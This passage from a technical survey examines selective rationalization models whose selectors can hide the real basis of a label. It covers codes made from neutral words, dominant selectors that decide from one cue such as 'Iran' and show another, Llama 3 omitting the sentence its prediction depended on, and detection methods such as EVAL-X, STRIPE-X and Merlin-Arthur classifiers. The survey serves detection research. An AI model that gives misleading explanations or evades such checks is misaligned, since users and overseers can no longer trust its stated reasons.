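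Training can also turn a weak chance correlation into a strong signal. Suppose an untrained selector happens to produce the second row of the table. The predictor learns that "the" makes "negative" slightly more likely. This rewards the selector for keeping "the" in more negative reviews and fewer positive ones, which makes the word a better signal in the next round. Researchers call the end state degeneration, in which the selector and predictor settle on uninformative words and still predict well. In an example that Liu and colleagues admit they picked for effect, a model correctly rated a beer's appearance as positive with a single full stop as its rationale.

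They also trained a selector on beer-aroma reviews to keep about 10% of the text, with no reward for helping the predictor, so its choices were essentially arbitrary. A predictor trained on these fragments still reached about 95% accuracy on the training texts, but a predictor trained on full reviews reached only about 58% on the same fragments. They concluded that the fragments contained little sentiment.

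The experiment is better evidence about predictors than about selectors. This selector had no incentive to treat the two classes differently, and the 95% did not carry over to new reviews, so the predictor had probably memorised quirks of the training texts. The 58% may also understate the sentiment in the fragments, since the second predictor had never trained on fragments. But the result shows how readily a predictor learns from meaningless input, and such a predictor would give misleading feedback to a selector trained with it.

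A neutral signal can be smaller than a word. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a selector could keep commas for one class and full stops for another, or vary the number of capital letters. It could also leave one class without evidence. If it keeps praise in positive reviews and filler in negative ones, the predictor can label a review negative whenever the rationale contains no praise. A reader would see "the" and "is" as the reasons for the negative label, although the predictor had relied on the absence of praise.

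### Using one cue and showing another

The rationales described so far would look odd to a careful reader. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a "dominant selector", which decides based on one cue and then shows a different one that seems reasonable. In their invented review, the selector treats "Iran" as a sign of a negative review but passes "disappointed" to the predictor.

Suppose 70% of the reviews that contain "disappointed" are negative. If the selector always kept the word, the predictor could give "negative" a probability of only 0.70. But if the selector keeps it only after deciding from other words that the review is negative, and those decisions are right 90% of the time, the probability rises to 0.90. The word is then as informative as the hidden decision, by the same mechanism that turned "the" into a signal, but unlike "the", it also makes sense to a reader.

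Zheng and colleagues build a similar model in stages. A classifier reads the full text and chooses a label. A simple rule then picks the three most positive or most negative words, depending on that label, and a predictor learns from those words. For the sample review, a decision of "negative" might produce "dull", "too" and "long", while "positive" would put "fine" first. They then propose training an ordinary neural selector to imitate the first two stages. The result would look like any other selective model, but the label would still come from the hidden classifier.

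FRESH has a different purpose but is close to this design, because the words that reach its predictor depend on a support model that has read the full text. Training the two parts separately removes one incentive for encoding, but the selection can still depend on an earlier decision.

A selector can also hide important information without making the decision itself. In an example from Jethani and colleagues, a model has to predict the risk of death for patients with chest pain. A blood test for troponin, a sign of heart damage, determines which other evidence matters. If the result is abnormal, doctors need images of the heart, while a normal result may make a chest X-ray more useful. A selector can read the troponin value and pass on only the relevant images. The predictor can infer from the type of image whether the result was abnormal, so the rationale never includes troponin, even though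 it matters for every patient. Jethani and colleagues prove that a penalty on length favours leaving out such inputs.

How misleading a rationale is also depends on what users take it to mean. Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish a summary, which someone makes before reaching a decision, from evidence, which someone collects to support a decision already made. People expect a summary from a model that selects first and predicts second. But a selector trained on the labels can decide before it selects, so the true order may be predict, select, predict. Jacovi and Goldberg think a selector could be trusted to summarise only if it had no access to the task, and no model met that condition when they wrote. They would instead have the model predict from the full text and then select evidence.

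### Recovering decisions from the mask

To test whether masks carry information about the label, Jacovi and Goldberg trained a recurrent network to predict a selective model's decision from only the mask's ones and zeros, without the words. In a second test, a small classifier received ten numbers describing the rationale: how often each of eight punctuation marks and symbols occurred, the number of capital letters and the rationale's length. For comparison, they calculated the same ten numbers from the full text.

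The table gives the percentage of decisions that each classifier predicted correctly. The REINFORCE model is by Lei and colleagues, and HardKuma is by Bastings and colleagues. Results are missing where training did not converge. Jacovi and Goldberg's 2021 journal version has the same figures as their preprint.

| | IMDB, mask only | IMDB, ten counts | 20 Newsgroups, mask only | 20 Newsgroups, ten counts |
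|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | 50.0 (chance) | 51.2 (full text) | 5.0 (chance) | 8.9 (full text) |
| REINFORCE | 69.1 | 57.8 | no result | no result |
| HardKuma | no result | no result | 9.5 | 9.7 |
| FRESH | 54.2 | 52.5 | 11.1 | 12.5 |

Every result is above its comparison figure, and the REINFORCE model on IMDB stands out in both tests. Its selector and predictor trained together, so they could have developed a code. FRESH trains them separately, which removes that opportunity, and its IMDB results are much closer to the comparison figures. But these are single results for one dataset. On AG News, the mask-only figures were 41.4% for REINFORCE, 42.4% for HardKuma and 35.4% for FRESH, compared with 25% by chance, so masks from separately trained selectors can also carry information.

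Jacovi and Goldberg conclude only that nothing guarantees a predictor didn't use these signals, not that any predictor did. The mask-only network is a different model, which learned to use masks because it had no other input. A predictor that also receives the words may not use the pattern.

The figures for chance may also be too low, because they assume that the selective model gives every label equally often. If it labelled 54% of the reviews positive, a classifier that always predicted "positive" would be right 54% of the time without any mask, which is enough to account for FRESH's result on IMDB. On 20 Newsgroups, a weak model could easily put 11% of the posts into one group.

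Uneven predictions are a less likely explanation for the 69%. Half the IMDB reviews are positive, so a model that gets 12% of all reviews wrong can give the same label to at most 62% of them. To give one label to 69%, it would have to get at least 19% wrong. This assumes that the model in the test was about as accurate as in its published results, but Jacovi and Goldberg don't report its accuracy.

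An ordinary selector's mask can also help to predict the label, even when the selector has picked good evidence and the predictor has used only its meaning. Critics may need more words to explain a complaint than to express praise, or they may put positive and negative verdicts in different places. The mask also has one entry for each word, so it is as long as the text, and posts may be longer in some newsgroups than in others.

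The test with ten counts has a better comparison, because any pattern already in the full text should raise both figures. The gain over the full text is 6.6 points for REINFORCE on IMDB and 3.6 for FRESH on 20 Newsgroups, but only 1.2 for FRESH on IMDB and less than one for HardKuma. A gain can occur without the selector secretly encoding its decision. "IBM", "NHL" and "NASA" are good evidence for a topic, and a selector that keeps them will produce rationales with many capital letters. Jacovi and Goldberg also give only one full-text figure for each dataset, although the selective models would not all have made the same decisions.

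Low figures wouldn't rule out a dominant selector either. A selector that keeps "disappointed" because of "Iran" can do so without any unusual pattern or punctuation, so neither test would be likely to detect it.

### How selections react to small changes

Zheng and colleagues looked for evidence in the selector's behaviour instead. They trained HardKuma and REINFORCE models on film review sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, which have five labels from very negative to very positive. They then replaced one noun, verb or adjective at a time with a word of similar meaning, such as "story" with "narrative". Raters checked 100 of these changes and judged that 91 left the sentiment the same. They considered the original rationale still adequate in all 91.

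Of the word replacements that left the prediction the same, 33.5% altered HardKuma's rationale and 22.6% altered REINFORCE's. Only 29.6% of the differences in HardKuma's rationales were at the replaced word, and others were often five or more words away. With REINFORCE, 78.3% were at the replaced word.

They also tested whether people could learn to predict these effects. Graduate students with a background in machine learning first saw ten examples of how a model's rationale reacted to a changed word. They then had to tell the model's real selections from a false alternative in each of 20 new examples. They were right in 45 of 80 answers. Guessing would produce 40 correct answers on average, and 45 or more would not be unusual.

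This instability supports the claim that people don't understand the selector, but it isn't direct evidence of encoding. If two words are almost equally good evidence, a tiny change can make the selector switch from one to the other even when it isn't encoding a hidden message. HardKuma's figure may also overstate the instability, because Zheng and colleagues counted every word with a non-zero mask value as selected, so a shift from 0 to a small fraction counted as a change. Both models were small recurrent networks with accuracies of 47.3% and 43.3% on the five labels, so current models on full IMDB reviews may not be as unstable.

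### What the guarantee is still worth

Defenders of selective models can reply that the rationale still limits what the predictor used. Liu, Niu and colleagues call this "certification of exclusion", a guarantee that unselected words contribute nothing to the prediction. Jain and colleagues claim a narrower guarantee, about the words that contributed to the predictor's output, and concede that they don't clearly understand how the predictor uses those words. The narrower version is correct. With the mask fixed, no change to a dropped word can alter the label. LIME and attention weights offer no such guarantee for a classifier that reads the full text. How much the guarantee helps depends on which of the three uses of a rationale a person has in mind.

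In a dispute, the guarantee can work against the person affected. Suppose an applicant suspects that a model rejected their written application because it mentioned Iran. The organisation could truthfully answer that the rationale doesn't contain the word, so the predictor never received it, but the selector may have used the word to decide. It is just as difficult for an applicant to complain that the model ignored a passage, because the selector may have read it and let it influence the selection. The applicant can still argue that the selected words don't justify the outcome. This protects the applicant if the organisation has to defend its decisions on those words alone, even when the selector's reasons remain unknown.

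Developers get more from the guarantee because they can experiment. If a newsgroup model misclassifies a post and "Posting" isn't in the rationale, the developer knows that the predictor didn't receive that word. They can test whether the selector relied on it by removing it from the post and running the whole model again. But developers may be too quick to decide which component failed. If a selector wrongly decides that a review is positive and passes on only "nice", the predictor's answer is reasonable given its input. The developer might conclude that the selector missed some evidence, and train it to select more, when it had processed the evidence and misclassified the review. If the selector uses a code based on "the", retraining only the predictor might teach it a new code.

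Someone who takes advice from a model usually can't run such experiments and may not know the right answer. Jacovi and Goldberg compare two hypothetical models that both label a long, mixed review of a book holder as positive. One selects only the word "nice", and the other selects passages that summarise the review. The user can easily understand the single word but learns almost nothing from it about how the model weighed the product's price against its sturdiness. The summary seems more trustworthy, though a selector could have assembled it after deciding on the label.

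Users are therefore likely to judge the model by how sensible the selected words look, which can make them trust a label too little or too much. A rationale of "the" and a full stop would make them distrust a label that an accurate hidden classifier had produced. "Disappointed" would make them trust a label that came from a prejudice about Iran. The guarantee is true in both cases, but it doesn't help users tell which label to trust. Users who have the full text can at least use the rationale to find passages worth reading, then judge the text without relying on the model.

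## Detecting and preventing hidden decisions

Training loss and test accuracy don't reveal when a selector signals the label through its choice of words. Most proposed remedies train an additional network, either to work against the selector or to check the quality of its selections. One reverses the usual order and has the model predict the label before it selects words.

### Complement control

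The oldest of these methods targets degeneration, the tendency to settle on uninformative words. In *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, Yu, Chang and colleagues (2019) give an example from a review that criticises a beer's appearance, calling it "pretty gross" and comparing it to swamp water. One of their models selected a full stop, "looks" and two occurrences of "no" as its rationale, and left out "pretty gross".

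Degeneration leaves a trace, because the real evidence stays among the unselected words. Complement control adds a third network, the complement predictor, which learns to predict the label from those words. The selector then receives an extra penalty:

complement penalty = max(0, prediction loss − complement loss + h)

The researcher chooses the margin h. The penalty is zero once the complement predictor's loss is at least h higher than the predictor's. The selector therefore has to keep the predictor's loss low and the complement predictor's loss high.

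The next table applies this to the sample review, "The cast is fine but the plot is dull and far too long", with h = 0.5. The first selector uses the code in which the last word means "negative". Each total is the loss calculated earlier for the same rationale plus the complement penalty, which has a weight of 1.

| Selected words | p(negative) from the rationale | p(negative) from the other words | Complement penalty | Total loss |
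|---|---|---|---|---|
| "long" | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.446 | 0.512 |
| "dull" and "far too long" | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.160 |

The code had a lower loss than the four-word rationale without the penalty (0.066 compared with 0.160). Adding the penalty makes the code's loss much higher than the rationale's, because the code leaves "dull" unselected and the complement predictor can use it.

Yu and colleagues gave the method a hard test by combining it with a selector that explicitly predicts the label before selecting words. A classifier reads the full text, and the selector receives its predicted label as an additional input. This should improve accuracy, but it also makes it easier for the selector to encode the label. The table shows results on beer reviews with 10% of the words selected, including precision against human highlights.

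| Model | Accuracy | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Lei and colleagues' design | 82.05 | 86.14 |
| with complement control | 83.45 | 86.54 |
| Selector that receives a predicted label | 87.10 | 68.37 |
| with complement control | 86.16 | 85.67 |

A classifier that read the full reviews scored 87.59. The selector with a predicted label nearly matched it, but almost a third of its selected words were outside the human highlights. Complement control restored the precision but lowered accuracy by about one point.

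The method left some evidence in the unselected words. On a harder version of the task that kept only the sentences about appearance, a network given the unselected words was right 73.6% of the time, down from 85.8% without complement control. For Lei and colleagues' design, the figure barely changed, from 74.6% to 73.2%. People who saw only the unselected words guessed the sentiment correctly in 58.0% of cases with the full method and 63.5% with Lei and colleagues' design.

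A selector can also meet the complement predictor's constraint while still using a code to signal the label. If it selects all the real evidence and adds one signal word, nothing useful remains outside the rationale, and the predictor that reads the rationale can still rely on the signal.

### A predictor trained on random words

Jethani and colleagues check the rationale itself instead of the words left over. Their evaluation method, EVAL-X, measures how well a network can predict from the selected words if it has never learned from the selector's choices. It has three steps:

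1. For each training text, keep or hide every word at random, with a probability of one half.
2. Train an evaluator to predict the label from the words that remain.
3. Give the evaluator the rationales of the model under test, and measure its accuracy.

Suppose a selector keeps "the" in 90% of negative reviews and 10% of positive ones, and selects nothing else. The model's predictor learns this pattern and is right 90% of the time. The evaluator is trained on randomly selected words, so it sees "the" equally often in both classes, and the probability of "negative" given "the" is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5. It can therefore only guess, and the gap between 90% and 50% accuracy shows that the selector was using "the" to signal the label. "Dull" would still help the evaluator, because it is more common in negative reviews.

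Training a new predictor on the selector's own rationales would not work as a check, because the new predictor would learn what "the" stands for, just as the original did.

REAL-X builds this check into training. Its predictor learns only from randomly chosen words, and its selector learns to pick a few words from which that predictor gets the label right, so selecting "the" no longer helps the selector meet its training objective.

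Jethani and colleagues tested both methods on pictures of handwritten digits. They compared REAL-X with L2X and INVASE, two jointly trained methods, and with BASE-X, a version of REAL-X whose predictor does learn from the selector's choices.

| Method | Accuracy of its own predictor | Accuracy under EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
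| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

L2X, the model from the previous section that identified digits from the position of a single pixel, fell to about chance accuracy under EVAL-X. The comparison between BASE-X and REAL-X is the most informative, because the two differ mainly in how the predictor trains. Their ordinary accuracies differ by one point, but their accuracies under EVAL-X differ by 30 points.

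Two radiologists also ranked the four methods' selections on 50 chest X-rays by whether the selections showed enough to diagnose an enlarged heart. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, and the other three methods ranged from 2.29 to 3.57.

### A formal definition of encoding

Jethani and colleagues expected REAL-X to rule out encoding, but Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, found that it can still occur. Their definition compares two probabilities. A selector encodes if, for some of the rationales it produces,

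P(label | these words are in the text and the selector chose them) ≠ P(label | these words are in the text)

In the "the" example, the left side is 0.90 and the right side is 0.50, so the selector encodes. A selector that kept "the" equally often in both classes would have 0.50 on both sides. A dominant selector also encodes if it keeps a sensible-looking word such as "disappointed" because of other words, since its choice makes the word a stronger sign of a negative review.

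A selector that doesn't encode therefore shows all the informative words its choices depend on. Puli and colleagues call this property "what you see is what you get".

A small artificial example with three fair coins, A, B and C, tests which scores detect encoding. The label matches A with a probability of 0.9 if C lands heads, and matches B with the same probability if C lands tails. A selector that shows A after heads and B after tails always shows the coin the label is likely to match, but it hides C. Coin A matches the label 70% of the time overall, the average of 90% and 50%, but 90% of the time when the selector shows it, so this selector encodes.

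Deletion tests do not detect this problem. Once the selector's coin is deleted, only C and the irrelevant coin remain, and together they carry no information about the label. A test that looks for evidence in the remainder therefore gives this selector a perfect score. The selector would pass complement control for the same reason.

EVAL-X does better. Its score here is the average log probability that the evaluator gives the correct label, so values closer to 0 are better. The table compares the encoding selector with two honest ones. The encoding measure is the information that the selector's choice adds about the label beyond the selected values. STRIPE-X, the score that Puli and colleagues propose, subtracts a multiple of this measure (they used 20) from the EVAL-X score.

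| What the selector shows | Encodes | EVAL-X | Encoding measure | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C and the coin that matters | no | −0.325 | 0 | −0.325 |
| Only the coin that matters | yes | −0.441 | 0.102 | −2.48 |
| Always A | no | −0.611 | 0 | −0.611 |

The non-encoding selector that shows two coins gets the best EVAL-X score. Puli and colleagues prove that, in general, no encoding selector can reach the highest possible EVAL-X score. But if the selector may show only one coin, the encoding selector scores higher than the one that always shows A, so training for a high EVAL-X score favours encoding. STRIPE-X ranks both non-encoding selectors above the encoding one. In this example, a STRIPE-X score below −0.693, the value for guessing the label without any input, indicates encoding.

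REAL-X behaved as this analysis predicts when Puli and colleagues tested it on images made of four patches, two with a colour and two with a cat or a dog. The colour determined which animal set the label. REAL-X could select only one patch, and for every image it selected the animal that set the label and left out the colour. On the artificial datasets that Jethani and colleagues built, REAL-X had always selected the input that played the colour's role, but it was allowed to select several inputs. A strict length limit, which most selective models have, can therefore bring encoding back.

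Another test used film reviews made from a template. Each review used one adjective for the writer's day and another for the film, and its last sentence either left the adjectives as they were or told the reader to swap them. The language model Llama 3 had to predict the sentiment and list every word it had based its prediction on. In more than 70% of the reviews, it listed the adjective that described the film but not the last sentence, which determined which adjective that was. The STRIPE-X score was −2.78.

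STRIPE-X depends on two trained networks, one that predicts the label from any subset of words and one that predicts the selector's choice. If the second is inaccurate, STRIPE-X can wrongly flag a non-encoding selector when the multiple is large, or miss an encoding one when it is small.

### Merlin-Arthur classifiers

EVAL-X and STRIPE-X compare rationales using estimated probabilities, which are not guaranteed to be right. *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) derives a guarantee from error rates that can be measured on test data.

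Their design has two selectors, Merlin and Morgana, and a predictor, Arthur. Merlin selects words meant to lead Arthur to the correct label, while Morgana selects words from the same text meant to lead Arthur to the wrong one. Arthur's input doesn't show which selector chose the words, and Arthur can output "don't know".

Suppose Merlin and Arthur use "the" as a code for "negative". Morgana can then select "the" from a positive review, and Arthur gives the wrong label. To avoid this, Arthur learns to answer "don't know" when he receives "the". The code no longer helps Merlin, so he has to find words that Morgana can't easily find in positive reviews.

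The guarantee concerns precision, which has a different meaning here from its meaning in overlap scores. Take a text and Merlin's rationale for it, then draw another text at random from those that contain the same rationale. Precision is the average probability that the second text has the same label as the first. With two equally common labels, uninformative rationales have a precision of 0.5. Wäldchen and colleagues prove that

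precision ≥ 1 − ε₁ − kε₂ / (1 − ε₁ + kε₂/B)

Here ε₁ is the share of texts that Arthur fails to label correctly from Merlin's words, and ε₂ is the share on which Morgana gets him to give the wrong label. Each is taken for the class where it is higher. B is the size of the larger class divided by that of the smaller. k equals κ/r, where κ describes the data and r compares Morgana's success with Merlin's on texts where she could use one of his rationales.

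For balanced classes, with ε₁ at 0.10 and ε₂ at 0.05, the guaranteed precision depends heavily on k.

| κ | r | k | Guaranteed precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 0.54 |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 0.05 |

Asymmetric feature correlation, κ, is large when a group of features is spread across many texts in one class but concentrated in a few texts in the other. In an example from Wäldchen and colleagues, the first class has six pictures that each show a different fruit and one that shows six different fish. The second class has six pictures that each show one of those fish and one that shows all six fruits. Merlin can use any fruit to signal the first class and any fish to signal the second. Each fruit and each fish occurs once in each class, so the precision is only 0.5, but Morgana can exploit these signals in just two of the 14 pictures.

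Complement control has the same weakness. Twelve of the pictures contain only one object, so once the selector selects it, the complement predictor has nothing to use.

Researchers can measure both error rates, but they can't currently confirm that κ is small for a real dataset. The only general upper limit is the number of possible rationales per text. If Merlin had to select one unbroken span of 20 words from a 200-word review, he would have 181 choices. With κ at 181 and r at 1, the guaranteed precision in the example falls just below zero, so the bound is uninformative. Wäldchen and colleagues conjecture that Merlin would have difficulty finding such a group of features even if it exists. The guarantee also assumes two classes and a single correct label for every text. *Neural Concept Verifier* (2025), which builds on their method, also states the guarantee for two classes.

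In an experiment that resembles the worry about a hidden prejudice, Wäldchen and colleagues used census records to train a model to accept only men, while penalising Merlin for showing a person's sex. Merlin could select one item from each record. When Morgana did not influence the training, he selected "education" for men and "working hours" for women, so the choice of item revealed the sex. When training also required Arthur to resist Morgana, Merlin went back to showing the person's sex. A much larger penalty made him hide it again, but accuracy then fell to 0.45, close to chance, so the model no longer discriminated.

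The researchers had first removed marital status and family relationship from the records, because both are closely tied to sex and Merlin could have used them to communicate it. The method blocks associations that the selector creates, but not those already in the data. For example, "posting" would be an excellent rationale by this standard in the raw atheism and Christianity posts.

High precision also doesn't explain why Merlin selected one informative phrase over another. A mixed review may contain both "superb acting" and "dreadful plot", which in most reviews are reliable signs of opposite labels. Merlin's choice between them may depend on words outside the selected phrase.

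### Attacking the predictor

Liu and colleagues use a similar opponent in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, but they train it to repair the predictor and don't derive a bound. They start from the false correlation that a selector can create between a neutral word and a label.

They prove that a sufficiently flexible attacker can always reverse such a correlation. For example, if the selector keeps "the" mainly in negative reviews, the attacker can keep it mainly in positive ones. Training alternates between two steps. First, the attacker learns to select words that make the predictor give the wrong label. Then the selector and predictor train as usual, but the predictor also learns to give every label the same probability for the attacker's words.

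This could harm the predictor when a review contains real evidence for both labels. The attacker might select "fine" from the sample review, and the predictor would learn that praise means nothing. Liu and colleagues show that the harm is limited if real evidence for a label is at least as common in texts with that label as in the others. Suppose the selector can find "dull" in 30% of negative reviews, and the attacker can find it in 10% of positive ones. The predictor then learns to answer "negative" with a probability of (0.30 × 1 + 0.10 × 0.5) / 0.40 = 0.875. If the word were equally common in both classes, the probability would be 0.75, the lowest value possible under this condition.

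The same calculation shows that training with the attacker doesn't rule out a code. The word "the" appears in nearly every review of either class. If the selector always picks it from negative reviews and the attacker always picks it from positive ones, the predictor still gives "negative" a probability of 0.75 and labels every negative review correctly. But the prediction loss is 0.29, compared with 0.13 for "dull", so training no longer favours the code over good evidence.

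The next table compares Lei and colleagues' design with and without the attacker. Both versions use recurrent networks and select about 10% of the words. F1 measures the overlap between the selected words and human highlights.

| Dataset | Accuracy without | Accuracy with | F1 without | F1 with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beer appearance | 79.7 | 82.8 | 48.8 | 57.8 |
| Beer aroma | 82.9 | 86.3 | 63.7 | 66.6 |
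| Beer palate | 84.7 | 86.6 | 58.7 | 62.0 |
| Hotel location | 97.5 | 97.5 | 47.1 | 51.7 |
| Hotel service | 97.5 | 97.0 | 33.5 | 47.1 |
| Hotel cleanliness | 96.0 | 96.5 | 31.6 | 36.4 |

Overlap also improved on the beer reviews when the models selected about 20% or 30% of the words. Accuracy is a poor guide, most clearly on the hotel service reviews, where overlap rose by almost 14 points while accuracy fell by half a point. Each text result comes from a single random seed, but Liu and colleagues argue that chance is unlikely to explain consistent gains over so many settings.

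Overlap with human highlights is only indirect evidence about codes, so the attacker's success rate is also reported. On the beer reviews, this rate was very high against an ordinary model and around 50%, the same as random answers, against a predictor trained to resist the attacker. The high rate doesn't prove that the ordinary predictor had learned a code, because an attacker that selects "fine" from the sample review has found real praise. Telling a code from real praise would require someone to read the attacker's selections or give them to an evaluator trained on random words.

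A selector can still be dominant when the predictor resists attack. If "disappointed" is real evidence of a negative review, the predictor should respond to it, but the selector can pick that word because the review mentions Iran.

### Replacing the training criterion

Most selective models choose the words that have the highest mutual information with the label, meaning the words that most reduce uncertainty about it. The initial uncertainty is the same for every selection, so models minimise the uncertainty that remains, which they estimate from the predictor's loss. That estimate depends on which selector chose the words, so a selector that encodes the label in its choice of words can make them look more informative than they are.

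*Breaking Free from MMI*, the study of missing evidence in beer reviews, drops this criterion and replaces the loss with the norm of the network's final-layer vector (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). The vector (3, 4) has a norm of 5, and (0.3, 0.4) has a norm of 0.5. When a writer praises the food twice, as in the earlier example, the second phrase might still raise the norm, which would reward the selector for including both.

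This addresses missing evidence more directly than it addresses codes. Whether it discourages a code depends on how the network learned. A network trained on selections in which "the" signalled a label would have learned to use "the" and could respond to it strongly. Training on full texts or random words would not teach the network that association.

### Predicting before selecting

Jacovi and Goldberg accept that selectors make decisions and propose putting the decision first. Their procedure, predict-select-verify, has three steps:

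1. The predictor labels the full text.
2. The selector picks words that support this label.
3. The predictor labels the selected words alone, and the rationale counts as valid only if the label is the same.

The predictor classifies the sample review as "negative" from all 13 words. If the selector then picks "dull" and "far too long", the predictor has to classify the review as "negative" again from those four words. Jacovi and Goldberg use BERT as the predictor and include randomly highlighted texts in its training so that it can handle both complete and partial inputs.

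The model produces the label before the selector runs, so the selector can't influence it. Encoding a label in the choice of words would therefore achieve nothing, and producing a rationale doesn't reduce the model's accuracy. The rationale also supports the claim that its words alone are enough for the predictor to give the same label.

This method loses the guarantee that unselected words had no effect on the prediction. The full text produces the label, and the rationale may omit even the most important evidence. Suppose the predictor labels the review about Iran negative because of the country's name. The word "disappointed" alone might also produce a negative label, so it would pass the verification and hide the prejudice as effectively as before. The selector can therefore still give a misleading reason for the decision, even though, as Jacovi and Goldberg point out, it can no longer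 cause it.

Verification is also easy to pass, because it is a yes-or-no form of the sufficiency score and many selections may produce the same label, including a single trivial word such as "nice". Jacovi and Goldberg therefore add a comparison with an alternative label. The user highlights words that seem to support the alternative. If the predictor assigns the alternative label to those words alone, the procedure searches for the fewest additional words that restore the original label.

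In the sample review, a user might ask why the label isn't positive and highlight "fine". If the predictor labels "fine" alone as positive, but "fine" and "dull" together as negative, the user learns that "fine" did count towards a positive label and that "dull" outweighed it.

A news item about a software fault in Siemens telephones illustrates an automatic version. A model assigned the item to science and technology instead of business, but chose business when the title was removed. Adding back any one of the title words "Siemens", "Cell" or "Users" changed the answer back to science and technology. This is more informative for a developer than a list of technical words because it traces the error to the title.

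The examples are persuasive, but Jacovi and Goldberg don't measure whether the procedure helps people. The search can also require a lot of computation, since a 200-word review has up to 200 single words and 19,900 pairs to try.

### Applying the methods to IMDB and 20 Newsgroups

The main experiments with these methods used neither IMDB nor 20 Newsgroups.

| Method | Data |
|---|---|
| Complement control | Beer reviews, relations between two words in a sentence, questions about Ubuntu |
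| EVAL-X and REAL-X | Artificial data, handwritten digits, chest X-rays |
| STRIPE-X | Artificial data, pictures of cats and dogs, film reviews made from a template |
| Merlin-Arthur classifiers | Handwritten digits, census records |
| Attacker | Beer and hotel reviews, graphs |
| Predict-select-verify | Examples from AG News |

Jacovi and Goldberg used both datasets to test whether masks reveal the label, but they tested older selective models, not predict-select-verify.

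Some of the methods would need changes first. Complement control suits beer reviews better than film reviews. If a film review repeats its verdict, the method would penalise even a good rationale, because plenty of evidence would remain outside it.

EVAL-X's random masks would keep far too many words for IMDB. Keeping each word with a probability of one half leaves about 100 words of a 200-word review, and the chance of keeping 20 or fewer is roughly one in 10³³. The evaluator would never train on rationales close to 10% of the review, so a low score might reflect unfamiliar input instead of a code. Masks that keep between 5% and 50% of the words, like those Hase and colleagues used for deletion tests, would reduce this problem.

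STRIPE-X is difficult to calculate for long reviews because a selector rarely chooses exactly the same positions in two of them, which leaves little data for learning when it chooses a given set. Puli and colleagues could calculate the score for Llama 3 from its five most common selections only because the reviews followed a template.

The Merlin-Arthur guarantee covers two classes, so it could apply to IMDB but not to the full 20 Newsgroups task. The attacker is easier to transfer to 20 groups. It would target a randomly chosen wrong group, and the predictor would learn to give each group a probability of 5% when given the attacker's words.

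Distillation is the only proposed safeguard with results on IMDB. Dai and Goebel expect it to restrict hidden codes. This is plausible for codes the student would develop itself, since any departure from the teacher's mask increases the loss. But a student that imitates its teacher perfectly also copies any code the teacher has, and the student's predictor learns what the signal words stand for.

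Dai and Goebel's accuracy figures don't test the suggestion, because good selections and a copied code would both raise the student's accuracy. An evaluator trained on random selections of suitable lengths could separate the two explanations. If it predicted the labels from the student's rationales about as well as the student's own predictor does, most of the evidence would be in the words themselves. A large gap, like the one for L2X on the digits, would suggest a code. The same comparison for the teacher would show whether the student had inherited the code.
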